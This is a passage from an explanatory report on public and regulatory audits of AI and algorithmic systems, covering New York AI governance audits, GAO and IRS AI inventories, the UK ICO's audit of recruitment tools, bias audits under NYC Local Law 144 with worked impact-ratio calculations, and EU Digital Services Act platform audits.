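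DiNapoli made three recommendations, asking the city to adopt a common framework for AI, identify gaps in its policies and fill them. His office published a follow-up on 27 August 2026, which found that the city's Office of Technology and Innovation had partially carried out all three, according to Smart Cities Dive. Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* reports that by April 2026 the city had written definitions of AI and preliminary guidance on generative AI, set up a steering committee and started to develop a risk-assessment process.

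The city still lacked:

- requirements for approving an AI tool;
- procedures for data quality, and for monitoring accuracy and bias;
- a definition of acceptable use;
- a complete inventory of the tools its agencies use;
- a formal way for the public to raise concerns.

Agencies also took part in risk assessments voluntarily. The completed items are mostly documents and meetings, while the missing ones would let the city stop a bad tool or notice a failing one. A spokesperson replied that the city's latest annual report listed a record number of algorithmic tools. City law also required the city to set up an Office of Algorithmic Accountability by June 2026 to assess tools and handle complaints. By early September the city had budgeted for six positions but announced nothing further.

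The same technology office responded very differently to an audit by the New York City Comptroller (2025), the city's own auditor. It disagreed with all seven recommendations and, according to the Comptroller, chose not to make any changes. The audit examined MyCity, a website meant to bring city services together, and its AI chatbot, which did not give consistently accurate answers. The city had spent more than $100 million on the programme.

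### New York State's own agencies

In April 2025 New York State Comptroller Thomas DiNapoli published an audit of four state agencies, responsible for older people, prisons, motor vehicles and transport. None of the four had periodically reviewed its AI for accuracy or bias. The state's AI policy was eight pages long and had two sentences on managing bias, according to Government Technology's *New York State Needs Better AI Governance, Report Says*. Later that year DiNapoli audited New York City's enforcement of its law on automated hiring tools.

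The prison service used AI to monitor prisoners' phone calls. *State audit warns of major gaps in oversight as AI spreads* (2025) reports that the vendor claimed to have reduced bias, but the auditors couldn't verify whether its measures worked, and the prison service had no plan for measuring the error rate. An audit office's right to see an agency's documents is of little use if the agency never asked its supplier for them.

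DiNapoli made seven recommendations. He asked the state's Office of Information Technology Services to strengthen its AI policy, train staff and support the agencies, and he asked the agencies to set up their own rules and regular audits. The motor vehicles department had exempted its facial recognition software from the policy, and he recommended that it review that decision with the technology office. The department disputed some findings but agreed to make changes.

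*New York Is Struggling to Track Its Own AI Use* (Zou, 2026) reports that the technology office revised its policy in response to the audit, published a first inventory of AI systems in December 2025 and gave agencies more training. But the inventory did not include the facial recognition software, which the motor vehicles department has used since 2010. In June 2026 the technology office also dropped a rule requiring certain agencies to assess risks jointly with it. Agencies now do this largely on their own, although DiNapoli had asked for more central support.

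### GAO's framework and an audit that used it

GAO wrote its framework after a forum with experts from government, industry and non-profit organisations, and published it as *Artificial Intelligence* (2021). The framework groups good practices under four principles, which GAO defines as follows:

- Governance means having processes to manage, operate and oversee the system.
- Data covers the quality, reliability and representativeness of what goes into it.
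- Performance means that the results fit the programme's objectives.
- Monitoring means checking that the system stays reliable and relevant over time.

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) applied the framework to a tool at the Department of Homeland Security. The tool detects personal information in cybersecurity data so that the department doesn't share it unnecessarily. The auditors selected 11 practices that covered all four principles and suited a system at an early stage. The department had fully adopted four and partly adopted five. It had not adopted the other two, which call for documenting the sources of the tool's data and assessing the data's reliability.

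In the invented benefits case, those two practices would have exposed the skewed training data. The count of four out of 11 is weak evidence of how well the homeland security tool works, because GAO checked how the department managed the tool, and a well-documented tool could still miss a lot of personal information. Readers also can't compare the count with another agency's, since GAO picks the practices to suit each system.

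### Australia's tax office

The Australian National Audit Office (ANAO) found that 74% of the AI models the tax office had in production in August 2024 had no completed data ethics assessment. The tax office had 43 models of its own in production that May. Without a completed assessment, it could not show that it had considered whether a model might harm taxpayers, though a missing assessment doesn't prove harm.

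ANAO's *Governance of artificial intelligence at the Australian Taxation Office* concluded that the arrangements for adopting AI were "partly effective" and made seven recommendations. The tax office accepted them in full in *ATO welcomes ANAO audit report on Governance of AI* (2025). A later auditor can easily repeat this kind of audit by counting the assessments again.

### Why an inventory has to come first

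An auditor can only choose from systems it knows about. The Netherlands Court of Audit selected its nine algorithms by risk, and the Australian National Audit Office (ANAO) could calculate a percentage because it knew the total number of models. If an agency leaves its most harmful tool off the list, the auditor may examine several harmless ones and report no problems.

GAO's audit of the IRS found faults in the inventory of AI uses that the law requires the agency to keep. The inventory listed 10 uses in August 2022 and 126 in June 2025. GAO found faults in 62 entries, and more than a quarter of the listed uses had no stated benefit. The inventory also left out tools that criminal investigators used to gather online information, and had previously left out AI that a contractor, ID.me, used to verify taxpayers' identities. IRS officials had not known that ID.me was using AI. The agency had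 suspended its quality reviews of the inventory in early 2025 after losing staff.

GAO and the IRS also disagreed about what counts as a single use of AI. The IRS had built a model to select tax returns for research audits, and two other units now used it to select people for audits based on risk. The IRS listed these uses as one entry because their goals were similar. GAO wanted separate entries because each use affects different taxpayers and could carry its own risks. An auditor who read only the single entry might assess the research use and miss the others.

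Defining AI also causes problems for these inventories. One of the two cybersecurity tools in the homeland security inventory turned out not to be AI. Under federal guidance, agencies were to list all regression models (a common statistical method) in 2023 but not in 2024, so an inventory could shrink without any change in what the agency used.

Hansen reports in *SBA falls short on mandated AI disclosure, GAO warns* that the Small Business Administration released no inventory of its AI systems from 2021 to 2024, partly because officials believed they had nothing to report, although the agency was using at least one. In an earlier review of 23 civilian agencies, GAO recommended that 15 improve their inventories.

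New York State's first AI inventory listed 19 tools from only 13 of the state's roughly 100 agencies. It did not include the state police. Agencies reported their own tools, and the technology office published the list with a warning that it had not independently validated the entries. Auditors can look for missing tools by searching contracts, as GAO suggested to the IRS, but suppliers don't always mention AI in them.

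Public inventories of AI uses are shorter than internal ones because agencies are allowed to withhold sensitive uses. In December 2024, the IRS listed 107 uses internally and 49 publicly, so journalists and affected taxpayers could see fewer than half of them.

### A regulator that audits companies

Public audit offices mostly examine government. For private companies, the nearest equivalent is a regulator with its own auditors. The UK Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, audited companies that make or supply AI recruitment tools between August 2023 and May 2024. The tools found candidates, scored applications or assessed people through games and interviews. According to the ICO's *AI tools in recruitment* (2024), auditors read policies and design documents, interviewed privacy and technical staff, and covered the same ten areas at each company, from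 security to human review.

They made 296 recommendations. The companies accepted 97% and partially accepted the rest. Among the findings:

- Some tools let recruiters filter out candidates with certain protected characteristics.
- Several companies guessed candidates' gender and ethnicity, often from their names, and used the guesses to test for bias. The ICO considered this too inaccurate and often found no lawful basis for it.
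- One company had not formally tested its tool's accuracy before launch and relied on it being "at least better than random".
- Another said it kept profiles for one year, but restarted the clock whenever it updated one, so it kept most of them indefinitely.

The third and fourth of these would be hard to find by sending test applications to a product. The guesses about ethnicity also weaken any bias test that relies on them, because a real difference between two groups can look smaller than it is if a company misclassifies many candidates.

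The companies took part voluntarily, so those with serious faults to hide had more reason to decline. The ICO (2024) described the sample as "several providers and developers", and its report uses labels such as "Organisation A" instead of names. An employer therefore can't tell from the report whether the ICO found faults in the tool it uses. Buolamwini and Gebru named the companies in their face-analysis study, which allowed customers to put pressure on them directly. But anonymity probably made companies more willing to let the ICO see their files.

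The audits also left out generative AI and tools that analyse biometric data, such as emotion detection in video interviews. In describing its method, the ICO lists documents and interviews but does not mention testing the tools itself, so its findings on accuracy depend largely on what the companies had measured.

### Access, speed and force

Public auditors have found problems that outsiders probably couldn't, such as OxRec's swapped formulas and the missing access controls in the Netherlands. They also publish their results. But they have examined only a small share of the AI in use. The Dutch Court of Audit examined nine algorithms closely, and its later survey found 433 AI systems. In the UK, 70% of the government bodies surveyed for the National Audit Office's *Government encouraged to tackle barriers to realising the benefits of AI* were piloting or planning AI.

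Audits by public bodies are also slow. GAO's findings on the IRS inventory were nine months old when published, and the IRS had since issued a new AI policy. New York City's follow-up came three years after the original audit. The National Audit Office (2026), the UK's public spending watchdog, has written a guide to help audit committees inside public bodies oversee AI. These committees can ask questions every few months, but they belong to the organisation they oversee.

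Agencies usually agree to what auditors recommend. GAO's two audits and ANAO's produced 23 recommendations, and the agencies accepted all of them. Agreement does not ensure action, however, and New York City had not finished carrying out any of its three recommendations after three years. An agency can also refuse outright, as the MyCity case shows. A regulator is in a stronger position because it can enforce the law if a company ignores its advice. The ICO went back to companies with serious outstanding problems, reviewed their evidence and confirmed that they had started work on its recommendations.

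## New York City's compulsory bias audits of hiring tools

New York City makes employers commission audits of their hiring tools instead of auditing the tools with its own staff. Local Law 144, which the city council passed in November 2021, bars employers from screening people with certain automated tools unless an independent auditor has tested them for bias in the past year. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) calls it the first law in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. The city began enforcing it in July 2023, so researchers and state auditors have had time to study its results.

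### What an employer has to do

The law and the rules that implement it, both reproduced in City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021), apply to "automated employment decision tools". These are tools that use machine learning, statistics or similar techniques to produce a score, ranking or recommendation that substantially assists or replaces human judgement. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which enforces the law, defined "substantially assists or replaces" narrowly. A tool counts only if the employer does one of the following:

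- relies on the tool's output alone;
- gives the output more weight than any other criterion;
- uses the output to overrule other conclusions, including a person's.

The law applies to jobs based at an office in the city, at least part of the time, and to remote jobs attached to such an office. Employment agencies in the city have the same duties as employers. According to DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), a list of questions and answers, the law covers screening at any stage after someone applies. It does not cover tools that search a bank of résumés or invite people to apply.

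Before using a covered tool, the employer must publish a summary of the latest audit on its website. The summary gives the date of the audit, the source of the data, and the number of applicants, selection rate and impact ratio for each group. At least ten business days beforehand, the employer must also tell candidates who live in the city that it will use the tool and which qualifications the tool assesses. Candidates who live elsewhere have no right to this notice, even if the job is in the city.

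NYU Langone Health, a hospital group, objected to the waiting period in a comment on DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)* page. It had received 368,536 applications for 12,796 positions in one year and said a ten-day delay would prolong staff shortages. The final rules largely avoid this problem because an employer can post one general notice on the careers section of its website and wait only once, though applicants can easily miss such a notice.

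The notice must explain how to request an alternative selection process or a disability accommodation. The rules explicitly do not require an employer to provide an alternative process, so the only option for a candidate who objects to the tool may be not to apply. *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), by the law firm DLA Piper, therefore overstates the provision in describing it as a right to opt out.

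A first violation costs up to $500 and later ones cost between $500 and $1,500, with each day of unlawful use counted as a separate violation. Wright and colleagues put the theoretical maximum at $547,500 a year, or $1,500 a day. They point out that the law doesn't specify whether violations accumulate per tool, per applicant or per job posting.

### How the impact ratio works

Suppose a tool selects 40 of 200 women and 90 of 300 men for an interview. To get the impact ratios, the auditor compares each group's selection rate with the highest one:

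1. The women's selection rate is 40/200 = 20%.
2. The men's selection rate is 90/300 = 30%.
3. The men's impact ratio is 1.00, because they are the most selected group. The women's is 20/30 = 0.67.

People often compare the result with the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb from the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the agency that enforces laws against job discrimination. Under this rule, a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate generally counts as evidence of adverse impact. The women's ratio of 0.67 is below the 0.8 threshold, and the tool would have had to select 48 women, eight more than it did, to reach it.

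Local Law 144 sets no minimum impact ratio, and the four-fifths rule is not the legal test for discrimination. In one worked example in the city's rules, a tool scores applicants for "culture fit", and Asian women have an impact ratio of 0.33. An employer could publish that ratio, send the notices and keep using the tool without breaking Local Law 144. The employer might still break other laws against discrimination, as DCWP reminds employers.

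The auditor has to calculate the ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations such as Black women. The combinations can reveal differences that a comparison by sex or race alone would hide, as the face-analysis studies found, but the groups can be very small. In another of the city's examples, a tool selects 7 of 17 Native American women, for a ratio of 0.79. Selecting one more would have raised the ratio to 0.90. Auditors may leave out a group that makes up less than 2% of the data, but must explain why and still publish its numbers.

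Publishing the counts as well as the ratios lets readers check an audit. In the same example, the table by race lists 408 Hispanic applicants, of whom the tool selected 204, for a ratio of 0.97. The table of combined groups lists 395 Hispanic applicants and 172 selections, which gives a ratio of about 0.84. The totals by sex match the second table, so the first is probably wrong.

### What the ratio leaves out

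Some tools score applicants and leave the employer to choose the cutoff. For these tools, the rules replace the selection rate with a scoring rate, the share of a group that scores above the median. Suppose 200 women and 300 men apply, and 100 women and 150 men score above the median. Both groups have a scoring rate of 50%, so the impact ratio is 1.00. But if the employer interviews only the top 50 applicants, and 45 are men, then 15% of the men and 2.5% of the women get interviews. The audit doesn't have to report the ratio at the employer's actual cutoff, which is 0.17 in this example.

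The required calculations cover only sex, race and ethnicity, so an employer can publish excellent ratios for a tool that rejects older or disabled applicants. Wright and colleagues mention a case that the EEOC settled in 2023 over software that automatically rejected older applicants. An audit under Local Law 144 could have missed those rejections, although the law allows auditors to test for more than the minimum.

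The ratio also doesn't measure whether a tool picks people who can do the job. A lottery among many applicants would have impact ratios close to 1.00. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, Burrows (2026), a former chair of the EEOC, argues that under civil rights law, any screening method should be judged by whether it measures what the job requires. A low ratio doesn't prove discrimination either, since one group of applicants may have had more relevant experience. To interpret a ratio of 0.67, an auditor would need evidence of how well the people hired did in the job, which the city doesn't require.

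The audits also don't compare the tool with the recruiters it replaces. One member of the public told DCWP that a recruiter typically looks at a résumé for ten seconds and records no reason for rejecting it. If recruiters at the same company had an impact ratio of 0.5, a tool with a ratio of 0.67 would be an improvement. Wright and colleagues note that no law requires employers to disclose bias among human reviewers, so a candidate can't tell whether the tool or a recruiter would be fairer.

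### Data that can change the result

For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected every audit under the law that they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. They found 44 reports containing 116 audits, and concluded that the audits were inadequate as evaluations of bias, in large part because of problems with the data.

Many applicants don't state their sex or race. The auditor leaves them out of the calculation and reports how many there were. In an invented example, a tool selects 50 of 200 women and 90 of 300 men, for an impact ratio of 0.83. It also selects 20 of 100 people who didn't state their sex. If 60 of those people were women, of whom it selected 5, and the other 40 were men, of whom it selected 15, the full figures would be:

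| | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 260 | 55 | 21% | 0.68 |
| Men | 340 | 105 | 31% | 1.00 |

The published summary has to show that 100 people are missing but not how many of them the tool selected, so a reader couldn't work out how much the ratio might change. When Gerchick and colleagues allowed for missing data, they found that the tools could often fall below the four-fifths threshold.

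DCWP doesn't let auditors fill these gaps by guessing people's race or sex. There is a good reason for the ban, since the UK's data protection regulator found such guesses too inaccurate when it audited recruitment tools. But the ban leaves auditors with incomplete records and no approved way to estimate the missing data.

Employers can also share an audit that pools data from several companies, provided they contribute their own data or have never used the tool. The companies don't need to have used the tool for the same kind of job. Pooling gives the auditor larger groups, but it can hide one employer's results. Suppose a tool selects 10 of 100 women and 20 of 100 men at one company, so the ratio of the women's selection rate to the men's is 0.5. At the other companies in the pool, it selects 570 of 1,900 women and 580 of 1,900 men. The pooled ratio is 0.97, and the first company can publish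 it as its own.

If there isn't enough real data, the auditor can use test data. DCWP has set no requirements for test data and lets the auditor decide when the real data is insufficient. The summary must explain why the auditor used test data and where it came from. Gerchick and colleagues list problematic uses of test data among the main weaknesses of the audits they read.

Neither the law nor the rules require a new audit if the vendor retrains its model during the year, even though a newer model can have the opposite bias.

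### Who does the audits

An auditor must not have helped develop, distribute or use the tool. During the audit, the auditor must not work for the employer or the vendor or have a financial interest in either. DCWP keeps no list of approved auditors, and the rules set no minimum qualifications. Employers or vendors choose and pay the auditor, so the law leaves in place the conflict of interest that led pollution auditors in Gujarat to misreport. No one has rechecked a random sample of New York's audits against the original data, so it is unknown how often these auditors misreport.

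In a 2024 study by Groves and colleagues, as summarised by Gerchick and colleagues, auditors described trouble getting the data they needed. They also worried that the law is so open to interpretation that bad actors could pick favourable data or comply in form only. Access is difficult partly because the duties fall on employers, while the vendor usually holds the model and its training data. An employer that leases a tool may be unable to give its auditor either one. The law does not oblige the vendor to help, though many vendors have a commercial reason to, since customers in the city can't lawfully use a covered tool without an audit.

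### Why a missing audit may be legal

Few employers have published audits. In September 2023, two months after enforcement began, Fleischer-Black reported finding audit results from only five companies (*NYC AI Audit Law*). In a later, larger search, Wright and colleagues had 155 students act as job seekers and look for audit reports and notices on the websites of 391 employers. The students found audit reports from 18 employers (5%) and notices from 13 (3%).

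These numbers are surprisingly low for a city with so many employers, but they aren't a measure of how many employers broke the law. An employer with no published audit might:

- not use an automated hiring tool;
- use one without knowing about the law;
- have decided that the law doesn't cover its tool;
- still be looking for an auditor;
- have completed an audit and decided to withhold it;
- have posted the audit somewhere the students didn't look.

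An employer can legally avoid an audit by changing how much weight it gives a tool's score. If the score gets 40% of the weight and two other criteria get 30% each, the employer has to commission an audit. If it changes the weights to 33% for the score, 34% for an interview and 33% for experience, the law no longer covers the tool, even though it may reject nearly the same people. The employer decides for itself whether the tool is covered and doesn't have to tell anyone. Wright and colleagues call the result "null compliance", meaning that outsiders can confirm that some employers comply but can't establish that the others don't.

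Gerchick and colleagues had similar trouble, finding audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. They cite an industry report that more than 98% of those companies use software to track applicants, but much of that software may fall outside the city's definition, and some of the companies may not hire in New York.

The results that employers did publish look good. According to Gerchick and colleagues, the earlier study's 13 distinct reports contained 386 impact ratios, and 96% of them were above 0.8. The tools may treat groups fairly, or companies with bad results may not have published them, since a low ratio could help an applicant sue. Wright and colleagues argue that this risk gives employers an incentive not to find out whether their ratios are low, because a discrimination case can cost far more than the fines under Local Law 144. They conclude that researchers can't tell whether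 the law has reduced or increased discrimination in hiring.

The audits are also hard to find. No public register of them exists, and *Auditing the Audits* took six researchers hundreds of hours of searching. Some employers and auditors erased the previous audit by posting the new one at the same web address. The rules require employers to keep a summary online until six months after they last use the tool, but don't clearly require an archive of earlier years. A candidate rejected in 2024 may therefore be unable to find the audit that applied at the time.

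### What the state auditors found

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit calling DCWP's enforcement of the law from July 2023 to June 2025 "ineffective". *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* (Timko and Schmidt, 2026) describes the audit's method and results. Timko and Schmidt work for DCI, a consulting firm that offers services related to the bias audits the law requires.

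The state auditors first tested whether the public could complain by calling 311, the city's information line, to report problems with hiring tools. DLA Piper reports that 75% of the calls never reached DCWP, and *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, a technology company's blog post, gives the count as nine of 12. One caller was told to complain to the employer that had supposedly broken the law. The post also says DCWP received only two complaints in two years.

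Fixing the phone line would probably produce more complaints, but many candidates still wouldn't know enough to file one. Applicants usually learn about a hiring tool from the employer's notice, and an employer that ignores the law doesn't post one. DCWP also asks complainants for the tool's name and type, which a rejected applicant is unlikely to know.

The state auditors then repeated a review in which DCWP had looked at 32 companies and found one problem. They found 17 possible violations, which concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and how companies had published the results. DCWP had largely not used its workbook of formal procedures for such reviews or the technical help available from the city's Office of Technology and Innovation.

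The comparison is better evidence about DCWP's reviews than about employers in general. The 32 companies came from lists of published audits compiled by Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union, so the sample included only companies that had made some attempt to comply. DCWP has not confirmed the 17 possible violations, and one company could account for several of them.

DCWP agreed to adopt ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to give clearer instructions for complaints, train staff, track each complaint until the case closes, consult the technology office and monitor whether employers renew their audits each year. It also agreed, where appropriate, to interview companies and ask them to demonstrate their tools.

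DCWP declined to research why it receives so few complaints, to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint, or to fully investigate the possible violations the state auditors had found. It said it lacked resources and saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. The second argument is weak because DCWP received few complaints partly because calls were misdirected, as most of the test calls were, and its own review had missed most of what the state auditors found. Its concern about resources is more reasonable, since checking whether the law covers one employer's tool can require interviewing recruiters about how much weight they give to a score.

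Wright and colleagues wrote in 2024 that the law gave DCWP no power to investigate without a complaint. The Comptroller disagreed, and the text of the law supports that view. It lets the city's lawyers bring any appropriate action to correct a violation and doesn't require a complaint.

### What has changed in 2026

DCWP now has more capacity to enforce the law. Its new commissioner, Sam Levine, formerly ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. Mayor Zohran Mamdani has increased the department's budget and staff, and it has a new division for research and analysis. In a November warning to clients, *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), the law firm WilmerHale lists algorithmic decision-making among the department's priorities and advises companies to inventory their hiring tools. In the autumn, Levine set out an AI strategy that emphasised enforcing existing laws, according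 to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026).

These are signs of intent, but DCWP does not appear to have announced any penalty under Local Law 144 this year. In August, DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)* page let people file complaints online without an account, but it still carried the outdated notice that enforcement "will begin" in July 2023. The city's *Local Law 25 of 2026* also requires a study of how automated tools affect employees.

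A larger enforcement staff can correct only some of the law's problems. Others come from the calculation, from DCWP's rules or from the law itself:

| Problem | Where it comes from | What could fix it |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring rates ignore the employer's real cutoff | The audit calculation | DCWP could require ratios at the cutoff |
| Missing data can hide a low ratio | The audit calculation | DCWP could require selection rates for people who didn't state their sex or race |
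| Employers can avoid the law by changing how much weight a score gets | DCWP's definition of a covered tool | DCWP could broaden the definition |
| Vendors have no duty to give auditors access | The law | The city council could add one, within its powers over companies based elsewhere |
| A tool with a very low ratio can stay in use | The law | The council could set a limit or require an explanation |
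| Complaints go astray and reviews miss violations | Enforcement | DCWP could carry out the Comptroller's recommendations |

Gerchick and colleagues recommend collecting audits centrally in a standard format, which would help with both enforcement and research. If employers also had to register the tools they considered exempt and explain why, DCWP could check a sample of those decisions. Employers would have more paperwork, but the city could finally estimate how many of them break the law.

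### The federal rules behind the ratio

The city took its categories and method from federal employment rules that the Trump administration is trying to remove. Auditors compare groups taken from the EEO-1, a workforce report that employers file with the federal government. In July 2026 the EEOC proposed ending the requirement to file it (EEOC 2026). The city's definition refers directly to the form's categories, so DCWP might have to write them into its own rules.

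The four-fifths rule comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. In July, the National Law Review reported that the EEOC planned to rescind parts of these guidelines, with final action projected for November 2026 and the change to take effect in January 2027. The Justice Department has advised the EEOC that its guidelines on disparate impact are unconstitutional because they pressured employers to discriminate by race. Disparate impact means that a neutral-looking practice disadvantages one group, whatever the employer intended.

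Rescinding the guidelines would remove the federal benchmark that many readers of an audit use to decide whether an impact ratio is worrying, and the city has never set its own. The city's calculation would stay the same, because Local Law 144 requires employers to publish the ratio but does not require them to compare it with 0.8. The Daily Report's *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026) explains that legal liability for disparate impact would also remain.

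## Yearly audits of large online platforms in the European Union

The European Union also makes companies pay for outside audits and gives the auditors far more access than New York City does. The Digital Services Act (DSA), a law on online platforms and search engines, requires these audits. Its strictest rules apply to services that at least 10% of the EU population, about 45 million people, use each month. The European Commission designates these services, supervises them and can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide yearly turnover, according to *Digital Services Act* (Peers, 2026).

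Large platforms use algorithms to recommend content and to find posts that break the rules, so a DSA audit is partly an audit of AI. In August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine. A service's first audited period starts four months after the Commission notifies the provider of the designation, and the auditor must finish within a year of that start. The first DSA audit of ChatGPT should therefore be ready by about December 2027.

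### What the law requires

Article 37 of the DSA, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, requires an audit at least once a year at the platform's expense. The audit covers the platform's duties under the DSA and any codes of conduct it has signed. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) adds detailed rules on how to conduct the audit.

The auditor must not have sold the platform other services related to the audited matters in the previous 12 months, and must promise not to do so for 12 months afterwards. Its fee cannot depend on the result. It cannot audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row, a much looser limit than the three-year one in Gujarat, which failed to stop misreporting. The platform has to check that the firm it wants to hire is independent and competent, and no public body approves the choice.

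An audit then runs as follows:

1. The platform describes its internal controls and its benchmarks, the yardsticks it uses to judge whether it complies.
2. The auditor estimates the risk of reaching a wrong conclusion on each obligation, and plans its methods accordingly.
3. The auditor examines data, documents and algorithms, and interviews staff. The platform must open its IT systems, test environments and premises, so white-box access is possible.
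4. The auditor tests the platform's controls. It must also test compliance directly, including the algorithms involved, wherever it has reasonable doubts.
5. It gives a conclusion on each obligation: "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". "Positive with comments" still means that the platform complied. A single negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative.
6. Within a month of receiving recommendations, the platform adopts an implementation report on what it will do. It can reject a recommendation, but must give its reasons and describe any alternative measures.

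The platform must publish the audit report within three months of the audit's completion, according to the official summary on EUR-Lex.

The auditor needs "reasonable assurance" for every conclusion, which the regulation defines as a high but not absolute level. Under the DSA, the auditor has to state whether the platform complies, while the weaker standard of limited assurance would have it state only that it had found no evidence of a significant error.

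### The first two rounds

Platforms published the first 19 audit reports in late 2024. Zornetta (2026), in *Beyond Self-Reporting*, recorded the conclusions for each service. Added up by auditor, the figures are:

| Auditor | Services | Complied | Partly complied | Did not comply | No conclusion because of a Commission investigation | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EY | 10, including Facebook, Instagram and YouTube | 583 | 33 | 4 | 28 | 0 |
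| Deloitte | Bing, Booking.com, LinkedIn, Zalando | 169 | 22 | 22 | 0 | 55 |
| KPMG | AliExpress, Amazon, TikTok | 162 | 38 | 4 | 25 | 0 |
| FTI Consulting | X | 72 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 2 |
| Holistic AI | Wikipedia | 77 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 19 | 1,063 | 93 | 39 | 53 | 57 |

The auditors found full compliance in 81% of cases. Deloitte's clients account for nearly all the inconclusive results, with 30 at Booking.com and 18 at Zalando. Each service had only one auditor, so the table can't show whether Deloitte demanded more evidence or its clients kept worse records.

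The regulation's three audit conclusions do not include "partly complied". The legend in an audit report on the Google Play app store, published by Google (2025), equates the term with "negative – except for", so a partial failure still counts as negative. This is how platforms can pass on most obligations while nearly all of them fail overall. In the first round, only Wikipedia's report contained no negative conclusion, according to *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*, an article in the Dutch professional magazine Compact. In the second round, published in late 2025, 19 of 23 services received a negative overall opinion, and only Stripchat, a pornography site, received a fully positive one.

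KPMG (2026), which audits several platforms itself, calculated that negative conclusions fell from 11% in the first round to 6% in the second. Positive conclusions rose from 72% to 79%, and the rest were positive with comments. These three categories add up to 100% each year, with no share for obligations on which the auditor reached no conclusion. Zornetta's counts also give 11% negative for the first round if one excludes those obligations and counts partial compliance as negative. Platforms may have improved, but the percentages also improve when an auditor withholds a conclusion where its predecessor gave a negative one.

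Many first-round failures concerned the reports that platforms must publish about content moderation. Twelve of the 19 services fully met the basic reporting duty. X left out the error rates of its automated moderation systems. Facebook and Instagram didn't report restrictions on users' ability to earn money, and gave no breakdown of moderation by type of violation for business content. In the second round, auditors gave more negative opinions on content moderation duties than on any others, according to KPMG.

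In its explanatory memorandum, the European Commission expected the audit reports to offer "a comparative basis for public scrutiny", but Zornetta found comparisons between platforms almost impossible because the reporting periods and methods differed. Most auditors followed ISAE 3000, an international standard for assurance on matters other than past financial accounts, but the auditors of X and Wikipedia didn't. Wikipedia's perfect score may therefore reflect a different audit method as well as better compliance.

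### Skipping what the Commission is investigating

The 53 conclusions that auditors withheld because of investigations concern some of the most important duties. *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (Holznagel, 2025) lists 14 provisions that EY did not assess at Facebook and six that KPMG did not assess at TikTok. Both lists include the protection of minors and the duty to assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as the spread of illegal content or harm to elections.

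EY's stated reason was that the Commission might hold significant evidence EY had not seen. The European Contact Group, an industry coalition that includes EY, Deloitte and KPMG, advises its members to withhold conclusions in many such cases. Albert (2025), in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, suspects these firms also fear legal trouble if the Commission later contradicts them.

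Holznagel replies that nothing in Article 37 lets an auditor skip a duty because a regulator is examining it. EY also confirmed that Meta, the owner of Facebook, had cooperated fully. Holznagel's objection is convincing, because an auditor can report what it found and mention that the Commission may know more. The regulation allows an auditor to explain why it couldn't reach reasonable assurance, but an auditor that stops work once an investigation opens has made little effort to reach it. According to Albert, the Commission had not formally addressed the practice as of December 2025.

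Although the Commission had been investigating X since December 2023, FTI Consulting still concluded that X had failed to assess and reduce systemic risks properly. X hadn't adequately examined how its recommender system, moderation and advertising affected those risks. It claimed to have a separate assessment of risks from its use of data but couldn't produce it. X's policy was to leave borderline posts online but reduce their reach, and FTI criticised X for treating this purely as a safeguard when the policy could also create risks.

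X declined to carry out these recommendations, arguing that the law was uncertain and that the Commission might disagree with FTI. For the second round it hired BDO, another member of the European Contact Group, and BDO gave no conclusion on matters the Commission was investigating. Of the 19 services in the first round, only X and AliExpress changed auditors. Changing auditors regularly can protect independence, but the DSA, like California's rules, lets a company replace an auditor that criticizes it.

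### Whose definitions count

Many words in the DSA, such as "timely" and "frequently", need interpretation. Holznagel expected auditors to explain what they took these words to require. Instead, EY copied the text of the law into its list of criteria for Facebook and added Meta's own definitions where they existed. EY's contract with Meta, which the rules require the auditor to attach to the report, stated that EY would not give opinions on legal interpretation.

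The audit report did at least make some of those definitions public. Facebook defines "timely" handling of a complaint as handling it within 72 hours. It considers a user to post illegal content "frequently" after seven infringements in a year, and the first penalty is a 24-hour block in the country concerned. Holznagel considers this surprisingly lenient, but EY had no criterion of its own to challenge it.

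The same gap can let a breach go unnoticed. Platforms must offer users at least one recommender option that isn't based on profiling. Campaign groups complained that Facebook and Instagram didn't remember this choice, so users had to keep making it. EY didn't mention the problem, but it would have had reason to check for it if it had first decided what a genuine choice requires.

Chapman (2025), in *From Ambiguity to Accountability*, compares the audits to financial auditing without standard definitions or procedures, where the result depends on which firm does the work. Deloitte, one of the auditors, reports in *Spotlight on the Year 1 DSA audit outcomes* that platforms interpreted terms differently.

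The Commission is partly responsible, because it instructed auditors in its regulation to base their criteria on the platform's benchmarks. If a platform meets its own benchmark but the auditor doubts that benchmark, the regulation's introduction calls for an opinion of "positive with comments", which still counts as compliance. Holznagel argues that this can apply only to measurements, since Article 37 requires auditors to assess compliance with the law, not the platform's reading of it. The regulation also forbids platforms from influencing the auditor's methods. An auditor could reconcile these rules by using the platform's figures but setting its own minimum, though a cautious firm has good legal grounds for not doing so.

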